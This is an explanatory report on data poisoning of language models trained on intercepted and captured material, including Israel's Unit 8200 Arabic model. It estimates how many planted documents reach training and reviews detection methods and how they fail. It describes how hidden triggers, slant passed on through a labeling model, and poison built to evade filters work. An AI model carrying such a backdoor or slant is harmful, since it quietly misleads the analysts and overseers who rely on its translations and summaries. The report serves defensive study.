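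Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had described it in a little-noticed 2024 lecture in Tel Aviv. He presented himself as the project's leader and said the team had tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". The sources expected the army to use the model to answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees on the project as reservists, said an officer could use such a system to find out whether two people had ever met.

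The unit first tried to use an existing model. OpenAI refused to let it install one on the unit's closed network, and the models of the time handled standard Arabic but not the spoken dialects. One source explained that the internet has hardly any transcripts of calls or private chats to train on. The Jerusalem Post reports that the unit's training data covered Palestinian and Lebanese dialects and militant groups' military vocabulary. The project sped up after October 2023, when specialists from Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the unit as reservists.

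One source put the training data at 100 billion words, only some of them from surveillance. Ten million phone calls of three minutes each, at 150 words a minute, would supply 4.5 billion words, so either the unit transcribed hundreds of millions of calls or most of the text came from somewhere else.

Language models often split an Arabic word into several tokens, so 100 billion words might be 100 to 250 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues trained their two largest from-scratch models on 140 and 260 billion tokens. If the unit trained its model in a similar way, its dataset is within the range where 250 documents were enough to implant the gibberish behavior. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the unit started from scratch or from an existing open model.

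The unit also had reason to keep almost everything. A security source told +972 Magazine that casual calls with no intelligence value were "gold" for training because they added more spoken Arabic. Israel controls the Palestinian telecommunications infrastructure, according to an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and a newer system lets officers play back the calls of many more ordinary people. A militant group under such surveillance could expect the army to record much of what its members say by phone.

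Most of the speakers are civilians. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objects that the army is using personal information from people who aren't suspected of a crime. Their conversations are clean data in a poisoning attack, and might do little to dilute planted documents that contain a rare trigger.

+972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had started using the model. About 18 months into the war, the New York Times described an Arabic chatbot probably built on it. According to Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarizes that report, the chatbot analyzed reactions in Arabic-speaking countries after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. It missed some modern slang and once answered with pictures of pipes instead of weapons. Officers who knew the dialects had to refine it. Ordinary gaps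 in training can explain such mistakes, but a backdoor that made the model misread one nickname would look much the same.

The army declined to answer specific questions about the model. It told +972 Magazine that professionals lead a "rigorous process" whenever it uses such tools, and told The Jerusalem Post that it could not detail how it processes information. It did not mention checks on training data in either statement. Later in 2025, Microsoft canceled the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services because of the mass surveillance, according to another article at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It is unclear whether this affected the language model.

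### Models in other services

There is less public evidence about other countries. +972 Magazine mentions a CIA tool similar to ChatGPT that analyzes publicly available information, and says British agencies are developing their own language models. Former American and British officials told the magazine that Israel was taking greater risks with AI in intelligence analysis than their own countries.

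In the United States, Scale AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama to make Defense Llama, which the government uses on classified networks. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) lists its training material as military doctrine, international humanitarian law and guides from the intelligence agencies. An adversary would find it hard to plant anything in that material.

The Pentagon plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until now, models on classified networks could read secret material but not learn from it. The training data could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which may quote or paraphrase captured text. The training would take place in accredited data centers, after a trial with unclassified data such as commercial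 satellite images.

AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, an article by US Army program manager Brandon Stackpole, describes a similar process. The model trains on selected classified documents inside a network with no internet connection, and analysts with security clearances then correct its answers. Stackpole argues that "the curated data means it only knows what we want it to know", but that doesn't follow if the collection includes captured documents, because a classification marking doesn't show who wrote a document. He names no particular system, so the article is weak evidence that such a model already exists.

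Ukraine has a tool that sorts publications from the Russian military and technical specialists, but dev.ua reports that it uses only open sources. Russians write some of that text too, and unlike the owner of a seized phone, they know outsiders will read it.

### Whether a general model would be enough

Unit 8200 built its own model partly because it could not get a commercial one onto its network. Large intelligence services now have more choice. The Israeli army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks. That month The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the government and Anthropic were finalizing a classified contract to preserve the National Security Agency's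 access to the company's products. By August the agency was talking to developers about access to their most advanced models, according to Defense One (2026). Access could mean anything from using a company's own service to running a copy of the model inside a government network.

A service can also give a general model captured material to read without training the model on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. The Israeli army's assistant Genie works this way with the army's own operational records. Ynet's *Like ChatGPT, only secret* cites the cost of training a military model, which can reach billions, as one reason for this approach.

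American rules favor the same approach. Feldman explains that, under guidance from November 2024, an agency that buys a finished model has not "collected" its training data if it can't access that data. But an agency that fine-tunes a model on information covered by its privacy rules, such as information about Americans, must follow the rules on keeping, searching and sharing that information. The Defense Department may keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. If one document in a training set reached that limit, the department might have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove a single document's influence without retraining. A service that discovered a poisoned letter after training would face the same difficulty.

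Feldman thinks these rules are a mistake and wants exemptions for models with strong privacy protections. He predicts that until the rules change, agencies will buy general models and attach search tools to them. The Pentagon's training plans suggest that the rules are less of an obstacle than he fears, at least for data that contains nothing about Americans.

Retrieval protects the model's weights. A planted letter can affect only the answers for which the search program finds it, and deleting the letter ends its influence. The letter can still mislead through a false statement or a hidden instruction to the model.

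The case for general models is strongest for answering questions and weaker for transcribing and translating millions of messages, where a small specialized model costs less to run. Unit 8200 already had smaller models for turning spoken Arabic into Hebrew text. An intelligence service might well buy a general model for its analysts and still fine-tune small ones on captured text for bulk transcription and translation.

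### From planted documents to a poison count

Suppose an adversary plants 5,000 documents. A service captures a fifth of them and selects a tenth of those for training, and 35 percent of the selected ones get past its filters. The number that reach the model is

poison count = documents planted × share captured × share selected × share surviving filters

= 5,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.35 = 35

Only the last share is based on a measurement, from the German–English test in which a web-harvesting tool kept 35.2 percent of the poisoned pairs. The other values are invented, and changing them would change the answer.

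With these shares, 0.7 percent of the planted documents get through. The table shows how many an adversary would have to plant to reach the counts from the experiments.

| Poisoned examples in the experiment | Implanted behavior | Documents planted to reach that count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Inserting a word into poems | About 1,400 |
| 50 to 90 | Switching from English to German | About 7,100 to 12,900 |
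| 250 | Writing gibberish, in pretraining | About 35,700 |
| 750 to 1,000 | Issuing an unauthorized command | About 107,000 to 143,000 |

The invented figure of 35 exceeds only the first of these, and ten poisoned poems worked less than 40 percent of the time on average. For language switching, 35 could be enough if the service used a high learning rate. It would be far too few to implant the unauthorized command in the experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues.

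In all four experiments, the attackers also wrote the training targets. If linguists wrote them instead, the 10-to-25-fold increase seen in classifiers would raise the estimate from 50–90 poisoned documents to 500–2,250, though the ratio for translation is unknown.

### Changing one value at a time

| Factor | Starting value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents planted | 5,000 | 500 gives 3.5 | 50,000 gives 350 |
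| Share captured | 0.2 | 0.02 gives 3.5 | 0.9 gives 158 |
| Share selected | 0.1 | 0.01 gives 3.5 | 0.9 gives 315 |
| Share surviving filters | 0.35 | 0.05 gives 5 | 0.95 gives 95 |

No share can exceed 1, so weaker filters could raise the count from 35 to at most 100, while selecting all the text would raise it to 350. How a service chooses its training text therefore matters more here than how much its filters let through, although a very good filter could still bring the count close to zero. The high value for the share that survives filtering is realistic for some languages. In the tests on South and Southeast Asian languages, at least 91 percent of the poisoned pairs survived.

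A service that intercepts most calls and trains on nearly all of them has high values in every row. With rates of 0.9 for capture, 0.9 for selection and 0.95 for survival, about 3,850 of the same 5,000 planted documents remain, which is more than any number in the previous table.

Suppose another service captures half a million messages and has linguists translate 5,000 of them, or 1 percent, for supervised fine-tuning. With the other starting values unchanged, three or four planted messages would reach the model, all correctly translated. The two services' exposure to the same adversary would differ about a thousandfold, mostly because of selection.

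Small errors in the inputs also multiply. The true count would be about 2 if all four values in the original example were too high by a factor of two, and 560 if all four were too low by the same factor. Neither side could narrow this range much, because only the adversary knows how many documents it planted and only the service knows how it selects and uses them.

### When the average is misleading

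Troops seize buildings and phones, so planted documents arrive together, and the number reaching the training set would vary more than if each had an independent 0.7 percent chance. With independent chances, the count would usually fall between 23 and 47 and would reach 50 only about 1 percent of the time.

Suppose all 5,000 documents are in one building that troops have a 20 percent chance of searching. Four times out of five, the poison count is zero. Otherwise, the service captures everything and the count is 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 = 175. The average is still 35, but the actual count is very unlikely to be near it. The attack has a one-in-five chance of greatly exceeding the range of 50 to 90, which someone who compared only the average with that range would miss.

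Selection isn't random either, so the share selected can be much higher or lower for poisoned documents than for the collection as a whole. Analysts who choose messages for their intelligence value would probably leave out a planted letter about flour deliveries, but a team that wants as much everyday speech as possible would keep it, just as Unit 8200 kept casual calls. Filters can also favor one kind of document, since a fluent planted letter may pass more easily than a hurried genuine one.

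### Short, transcribed and forwarded messages

The formula counts every document as one, whatever its length. Souly and colleagues did not test the effects of message length, transcription errors or removing duplicates, all of which matter for intercepts.

The 250 gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If a text message has about 20 tokens, the 35 messages in the example contain 700 tokens, less than half as many as one of those documents. The adversary might need only 250 text messages for a similar backdoor if success depends on the number of documents, but 21,000 if it depends on the total amount of text.

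Other runs by the same team suggest that poisoned text can be fairly short. In the German-switching experiment on Pythia, each passage was 2,048 tokens long, but only the 300 tokens after the trigger were in German. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo runs, an instruction told the model to answer questions briefly, so the counts of 50 to 90 came from short answers. However, those runs used a batch size of one, so each poisoned example had its own weight update.

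In continued pretraining, a short message seldom has a training passage to itself, because training programs usually pack several texts into one long passage to avoid wasting computing time. About a hundred 20-token messages fit into a passage as long as those Pythia was trained on. One poisoned message would then make up about 1 percent of the passage, and the weight adjustment would also depend on the other passages in the batch.

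Packing also makes the order of the messages important. If the service shuffles individual messages first, the 35 poisoned ones would mostly end up in different passages. If it keeps each phone's conversations together, all 35 could fit into one passage, and the model might update its weights on them only once per pass through the data. Concentrated poison was less efficient in the Pythia runs, but this is only indirect evidence, because those runs varied the number of poisoned passages in a batch, not the number of messages in a passage.

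Phone calls are longer. A three-minute call of 450 words has at least 450 tokens, so fewer than a thousand such calls would match the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment. But the service has to transcribe the calls first, and errors can break a trigger. Suppose a trigger has three words and the software gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would transcribe the whole trigger correctly 51 percent of the time (0.8³), so about 18 of 35 poisoned calls would contain it intact.

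The other 17 might still have some effect, since Pythia responded early on to phrases that resembled the trigger. The same transcription errors would occur when the service uses the model, so a backdoor that works on 90 percent of correct transcripts would work on about 46 percent of calls.

If the software makes the same error every time, transcribing a rare nickname as one common word, the poisoned calls still share a trigger. But that word also appears in many clean examples, which work against the poisoned ones.

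Forwarding increases the chance that a service captures a message. Suppose the 5,000 planted documents are 125 messages, each on 40 phones, and the service has an independent 20 percent chance of seizing any one phone. It will almost certainly capture every message at least once, with about eight copies of each. If it keeps all the copies, the poison count is 35, as before. If it removes duplicates before choosing its training text, the count falls to about four (125 × 0.1 × 0.35).

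Eight copies of one message may not have the same effect as eight different messages. Feldman cites research showing that models are more likely to memorize passages that appear often, so the copies do have some effect. But the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues all had different text around the trigger, which may have helped the models learn that the trigger was the part that mattered.

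Removing exact copies works less well on speech. If the same voice message is on two phones and the software transcribes it slightly differently for each, a program that looks for identical text will keep both versions. Duplicate removal can also help an attack by deleting clean copies. If the data contained 40 copies of a genuine announcement with a village's correct name and 30 differently worded poisoned messages about that village, duplicate removal would leave one copy of the announcement and all 30 poisoned messages.

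## Screening the data and testing the model

A service can look for poison in captured text before training and for strange behavior in the model afterward. Both searches are hard because there is little to find. Fifty poisoned messages make up only 0.1 percent of a collection of 50,000, and the behavior they implant may appear only when a message contains a particular name.

### Official guidance and provenance records

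In May 2025 the National Security Agency, the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to owners of national security systems, among others. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance covers three main risks: weak points in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. A table in the FBI's copy matches such risks to each stage of a system's life.

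The version of the guidance on the website of the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) calls for data that is free of malicious content and has no unintended duplicates or anomalies. This standard allows no poison at all, rather than setting a limit by rate or count. A service can't meet it with text its adversary wrote. The guidance appeared five months before Souly and colleagues published the 250-document result. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is older still. It describes a poisoning attacker as someone who controls a subset of the training data, but leaves open whether the subset's size or its share of the data matters.

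The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) covers detection and defense in a memorandum on data poisoning. Its main real-world cases are a Microsoft chatbot, web-scale datasets, a Russian propaganda network and a medical study, none of which involves captured material.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the joint guidance makes ten recommendations, including using trusted sources and tracking provenance (where each item of data came from). A digital signature can prove that nobody has changed a letter since troops seized it, but not that its writer was honest. Provenance records are still useful for captured material because planted documents tend to arrive together.

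If the records show that all 30 false translations of the village's name came from phones in one building, while 12 other translations are sound, a reviewer has a reason to look at those 30. A service could easily search for every name whose translations come mostly from a single seizure. Many results would be innocent, since a local nickname may be used in only one place, but the list would be far shorter than the full collection.

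The records also let a service retrain without a suspect batch and compare the two models. The service should remove the batch from the full collection, because Clarke and colleagues found that poison that seems harmless alone can take effect among clean examples. For each training pair, the records should show who or what wrote the target, so that analysts can find every translation by a labeling model that later proves unreliable.

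### Filters for odd text

Early defenses looked for words that didn't belong. ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, removes each word of a sentence in turn and measures the change in perplexity:

suspicion of a word = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without the word

Suppose "Thirty sacks of flour zq reached the mill" has a perplexity of 400, and deleting "zq" lowers it to 90. ONION gives "zq" a score of 310, the drop in perplexity, and deletes the word if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Deleting "flour" would lower the perplexity much less, or even raise it.

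Perplexity filtering works on a nonsense trigger in clean prose. In captured text, a misspelled word, a dialect spelling, a transcription error or a code name can raise perplexity just as much. A low threshold would therefore delete some of the words an analyst most needs, and it would still miss a planted letter written in ordinary language.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested two newer filters. One looks for words that are much more common in the suspect data than in a reference dataset. The other uses a language model to read 1,000 examples, list suspicious themes and remove every example that matches one. Both filters caught all the poisoned examples in a dataset where the trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". On a clean dataset, the word filter falsely flagged 3.6 percent of examples and the language-model filter flagged 7.8 percent.

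At those rates, a collection of 50,000 messages with 50 poisoned ones would produce about 1,800 false alarms from the first filter and 3,900 from the second. Deleting everything flagged would remove many clean messages. Reading it might be practical, since 1,850 messages of 20 words each would take one translator about 18 days. But both false-alarm rates come from tidy English questions and answers. Captured dialect would probably raise them, because code names are also rare in general text and common in the collection.

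### Poison with no visible sign

Draganov and colleagues then designed poison that contains nothing a filter could detect. They instructed a teacher model, Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or in which another model, fully informed of the attack, detected the slightest favorable sentiment. One surviving answer described an API, a standard way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary."

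Fine-tuning on such answers still passed on the preference, even to models from other companies. After training on the Reagan data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80 percent of its answers about its favorites, while models trained on clean answers almost never did. The two filters caught at most 5.8 percent of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they flagged clean data, even when they were given a description of the attack or a clean version of the data for comparison. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for only one of four targets.

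Draganov and colleagues also had another model paraphrase every answer. The effect varied a great deal, though they call it marginal. In GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78 to 24 percent, while mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 percent.

An adversary could not do this with tens or hundreds of planted messages. In most runs, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A commenter on the post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggested that the clean answers "push back" against the preference, whereas clean text without a rare trigger does not. Clean and poisoned examples compete in the same way in translation.

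The greater risk comes from the labeling model. If a service has one model translate or summarize its whole collection, every training target carries that model's slant. Summaries are probably more exposed than translations, because the attack was much stronger when the teacher had answered open-ended requests. Students trained on those answers named the target more than half the time, while those trained on answers to moderately open requests did so less than 20 percent of the time.

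Researchers disagree about whether the poison is invisible. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that later work found people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* lists a related possibility, that examples with very mild versions of a trait pass the filter and together produce a more obvious version of it.

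Feng and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. In the Phantom Transfer setting, LoRA passed on every preference more strongly, whatever the size of the added grids. PoisonForge found a similar difference, but used a much higher learning rate for LoRA. Feng and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and reported the one that gave the strongest transfer, so an unequal learning rate does not explain their result.

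The contrast was greatest in an experiment where the training data contained only numbers. A teacher model told to love cats wrote 25,800 number sequences. A student model trained on them named the cat as its favorite animal 3 percent of the time after full fine-tuning and 87 percent of the time with the smallest LoRA. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values had a similar effect to a smaller LoRA, so cautious fine-tuning may make inherited slants worse.

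### Tracing a behavior to its training examples

Once analysts have seen a model make a suspicious error, they can look for the examples that caused it. Many attribution methods use gradients. An example's gradient, ∇*L*, lists how much its loss would change if each weight increased slightly. If training takes a small step of size *η* on example *z*, the loss on the suspicious output *z*′ falls by about

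*η* ∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*L*(*z*′)

The dot means multiplying matching entries in the two lists and adding the products. A large positive result means training on *z* made the error more likely. Wallace and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to write poison that didn't contain its trigger, and a defender can use it to find such poison.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) want to use attribution to find the training data that causes unintended behavior. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses it to trace a loss of safety back to the data. Attribution could help analysts find a small amount of poison because it ranks the examples. If 50 of 50,000 translations were poisoned, random checks would find few of them, whereas a good ranking could put most of them in the first few hundred. But analysts need a bad output to start from, and a backdoor may not have produced one yet.

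GradDiff is meant to work without one. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post, that it identified the preferences in the Phantom Transfer data without being given them in advance. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, the data consisted of 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart, and GradDiff's labels for the four targets were British spelling, devotional language, American politics and Soviet history.

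According to the same summary, a second method chose 1 percent of the poisoned answers, or about 40, to replace with their clean counterparts. This cut mentions of the target from 63 to 31 percent, while replacing a random 1 percent cut them only to 61. If those figures are right, much of the harm came from few enough examples for a person to read. But the summary also reports negative early results in more realistic settings. The method also needs clean counterparts, which captured letters don't have. For machine translations, a service could create something similar by having a second model translate the same messages.

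### Why a random test set misses a rare trigger

The usual test of a translation model takes a random set of sentences and compares the output with reference translations. Suppose a trigger occurs once in 100,000 sentences. The chance that at least one of *n* random test sentences contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

| Test sentences | Chance that the trigger appears at all |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
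| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

Testers who try 1,000 sentences have a 99 percent chance of never activating the backdoor. If they do activate it, they will see one bad translation among the model's ordinary mistakes. If the finished model then translates 10 million sentences, the trigger will appear in about 100 of them.

A test built around names does much better with the same number of sentences. Testers could write 20 sentences for each of 500 important people and places, for a total of 10,000. If the trigger is one of those names and the backdoor works half the time, the chance that all 20 sentences with that name are translated correctly is about one in a million. If the trigger is a name that is not on the list, this test is no better than the random one.

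Questioning the model directly has a similar weakness. When Draganov and colleagues asked their models about their favorite things, a judge noticed something wrong in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30 percent of tests of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Feng and colleagues recommend also testing with everyday requests, such as for a short story, because a model may give an innocent answer about its favorite animal but still put that animal in its stories.

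### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2026, tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner first has the model generate text and collects recurring strings. It ranks these by their effect on the model's attention (the internal weighting of earlier words) and on its output probabilities. It then compares the model's answers with and without each candidate in the prompt.

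Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner on four models with known triggers, and it detected two. In those two, the trigger had appeared in 288 and 316 of 510 generated texts, and the scanner ranked it first.

The method depends on the trigger being a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning (2026)* describes a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. Of 512 texts sampled from that model, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can only rank triggers that the first step finds. A nickname would be a fixed string, so it suits the scanner better, though a model trained on captured messages would also produce many names that aren't triggers.

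Sun and colleagues also tried the scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning, which has no trigger to find. The scanner flagged none of them, although text from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content.

### Comparing the model with its original

Localize-and-Detect is a method for detecting task-level poisoning, developed by three researchers who had all worked on PoisonForge. They reused PoisonForge's design to test it. The auditor needs to query both the fine-tuned model and its base model, but does not need the training data or the weights. The auditor also needs a list of tasks that might be poisoned, which in this test had 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

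The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same prompt and continuation, and at every position the auditor compares the probabilities that they give to the next token. If these are *p* for the fine-tuned model and *q* for the base model, and *m* is their average, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

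*D* = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

The sums run over all possible next tokens. *D* ranges from 0, when the models agree completely, to 0.69. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 percent and the fine-tuned model gives each 50 percent, *D* is 0.10. The auditor averages *D* over all positions and prompts for a task, then keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

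Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so in the second stage the auditor examines what the models write. For each of the three tasks, the auditor samples up to 90 answers from each model. It then searches for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the base model's. Each string must also contain a meaningful word that was not in the prompt. If one of these strings appears in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers, the auditor reports poisoning.

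Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were poems, long stories or dialogue with a word, a sentence or a member of a category added.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models tested | 108 | 108 |
| Poisoned task among the three shortlisted | 73 | 81 |
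| Poisoned task correctly reported | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The method found the poisoned task in 117 of the 216 models, or 54 percent. It did much better on strong attacks, correctly reporting 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60 percent of their answers. In a larger set of 30 clean models, it flagged only one.

Models poisoned with fewer examples were harder to detect. When the researchers gave the second stage the task to examine, it detected 15 of 36 Llama models with 10 poisoned examples, 24 with 30 and 25 with 50. Most of the missed attacks were weak, but an adversary might be satisfied with a summarizer that slants a third of its summaries.

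The poisoned task also has to be on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean and identified the wrong task for the other eight. Skipping the first stage and searching all 141 tasks did not solve the problem, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The method was also less accurate when the training data was more varied. With 40 or 100 harmless tasks in the training set instead of 20, it identified the right task for at most two of 12 models, down from eight. A shortlist of ten restored the result but took about three times as much computation.

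A service already knows that its model summarizes or translates, so a list of tasks would help it little. It could instead list subjects, with a group of prompts for each important person, village or kind of message. A test on eight models offers some support for this. An earlier attack had altered the models to misbehave on a chosen concept, such as physics, and the first stage placed the right concept in the top three of 33 groups for seven of them.

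Access to a model's internals may not add much. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools can reveal the subject of a narrow fine-tuning dataset from changes in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. But a service already knows the subject of its own data and needs to find the small part that is hostile. In the Llama models, differences in two kinds of internal signal ranked the poisoned task in the top three for only 25 and 29 of the 108, compared with 73 for the output probabilities.

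The second stage also looks only for text that the fine-tuned model adds. If a poisoned summarizer leaves Karim out, there is no new string to find. An auditor could instead look for names that the base model includes in its summaries and the fine-tuned model omits. But good summaries omit names too, and Sun and colleagues did not test a model poisoned to leave something out.
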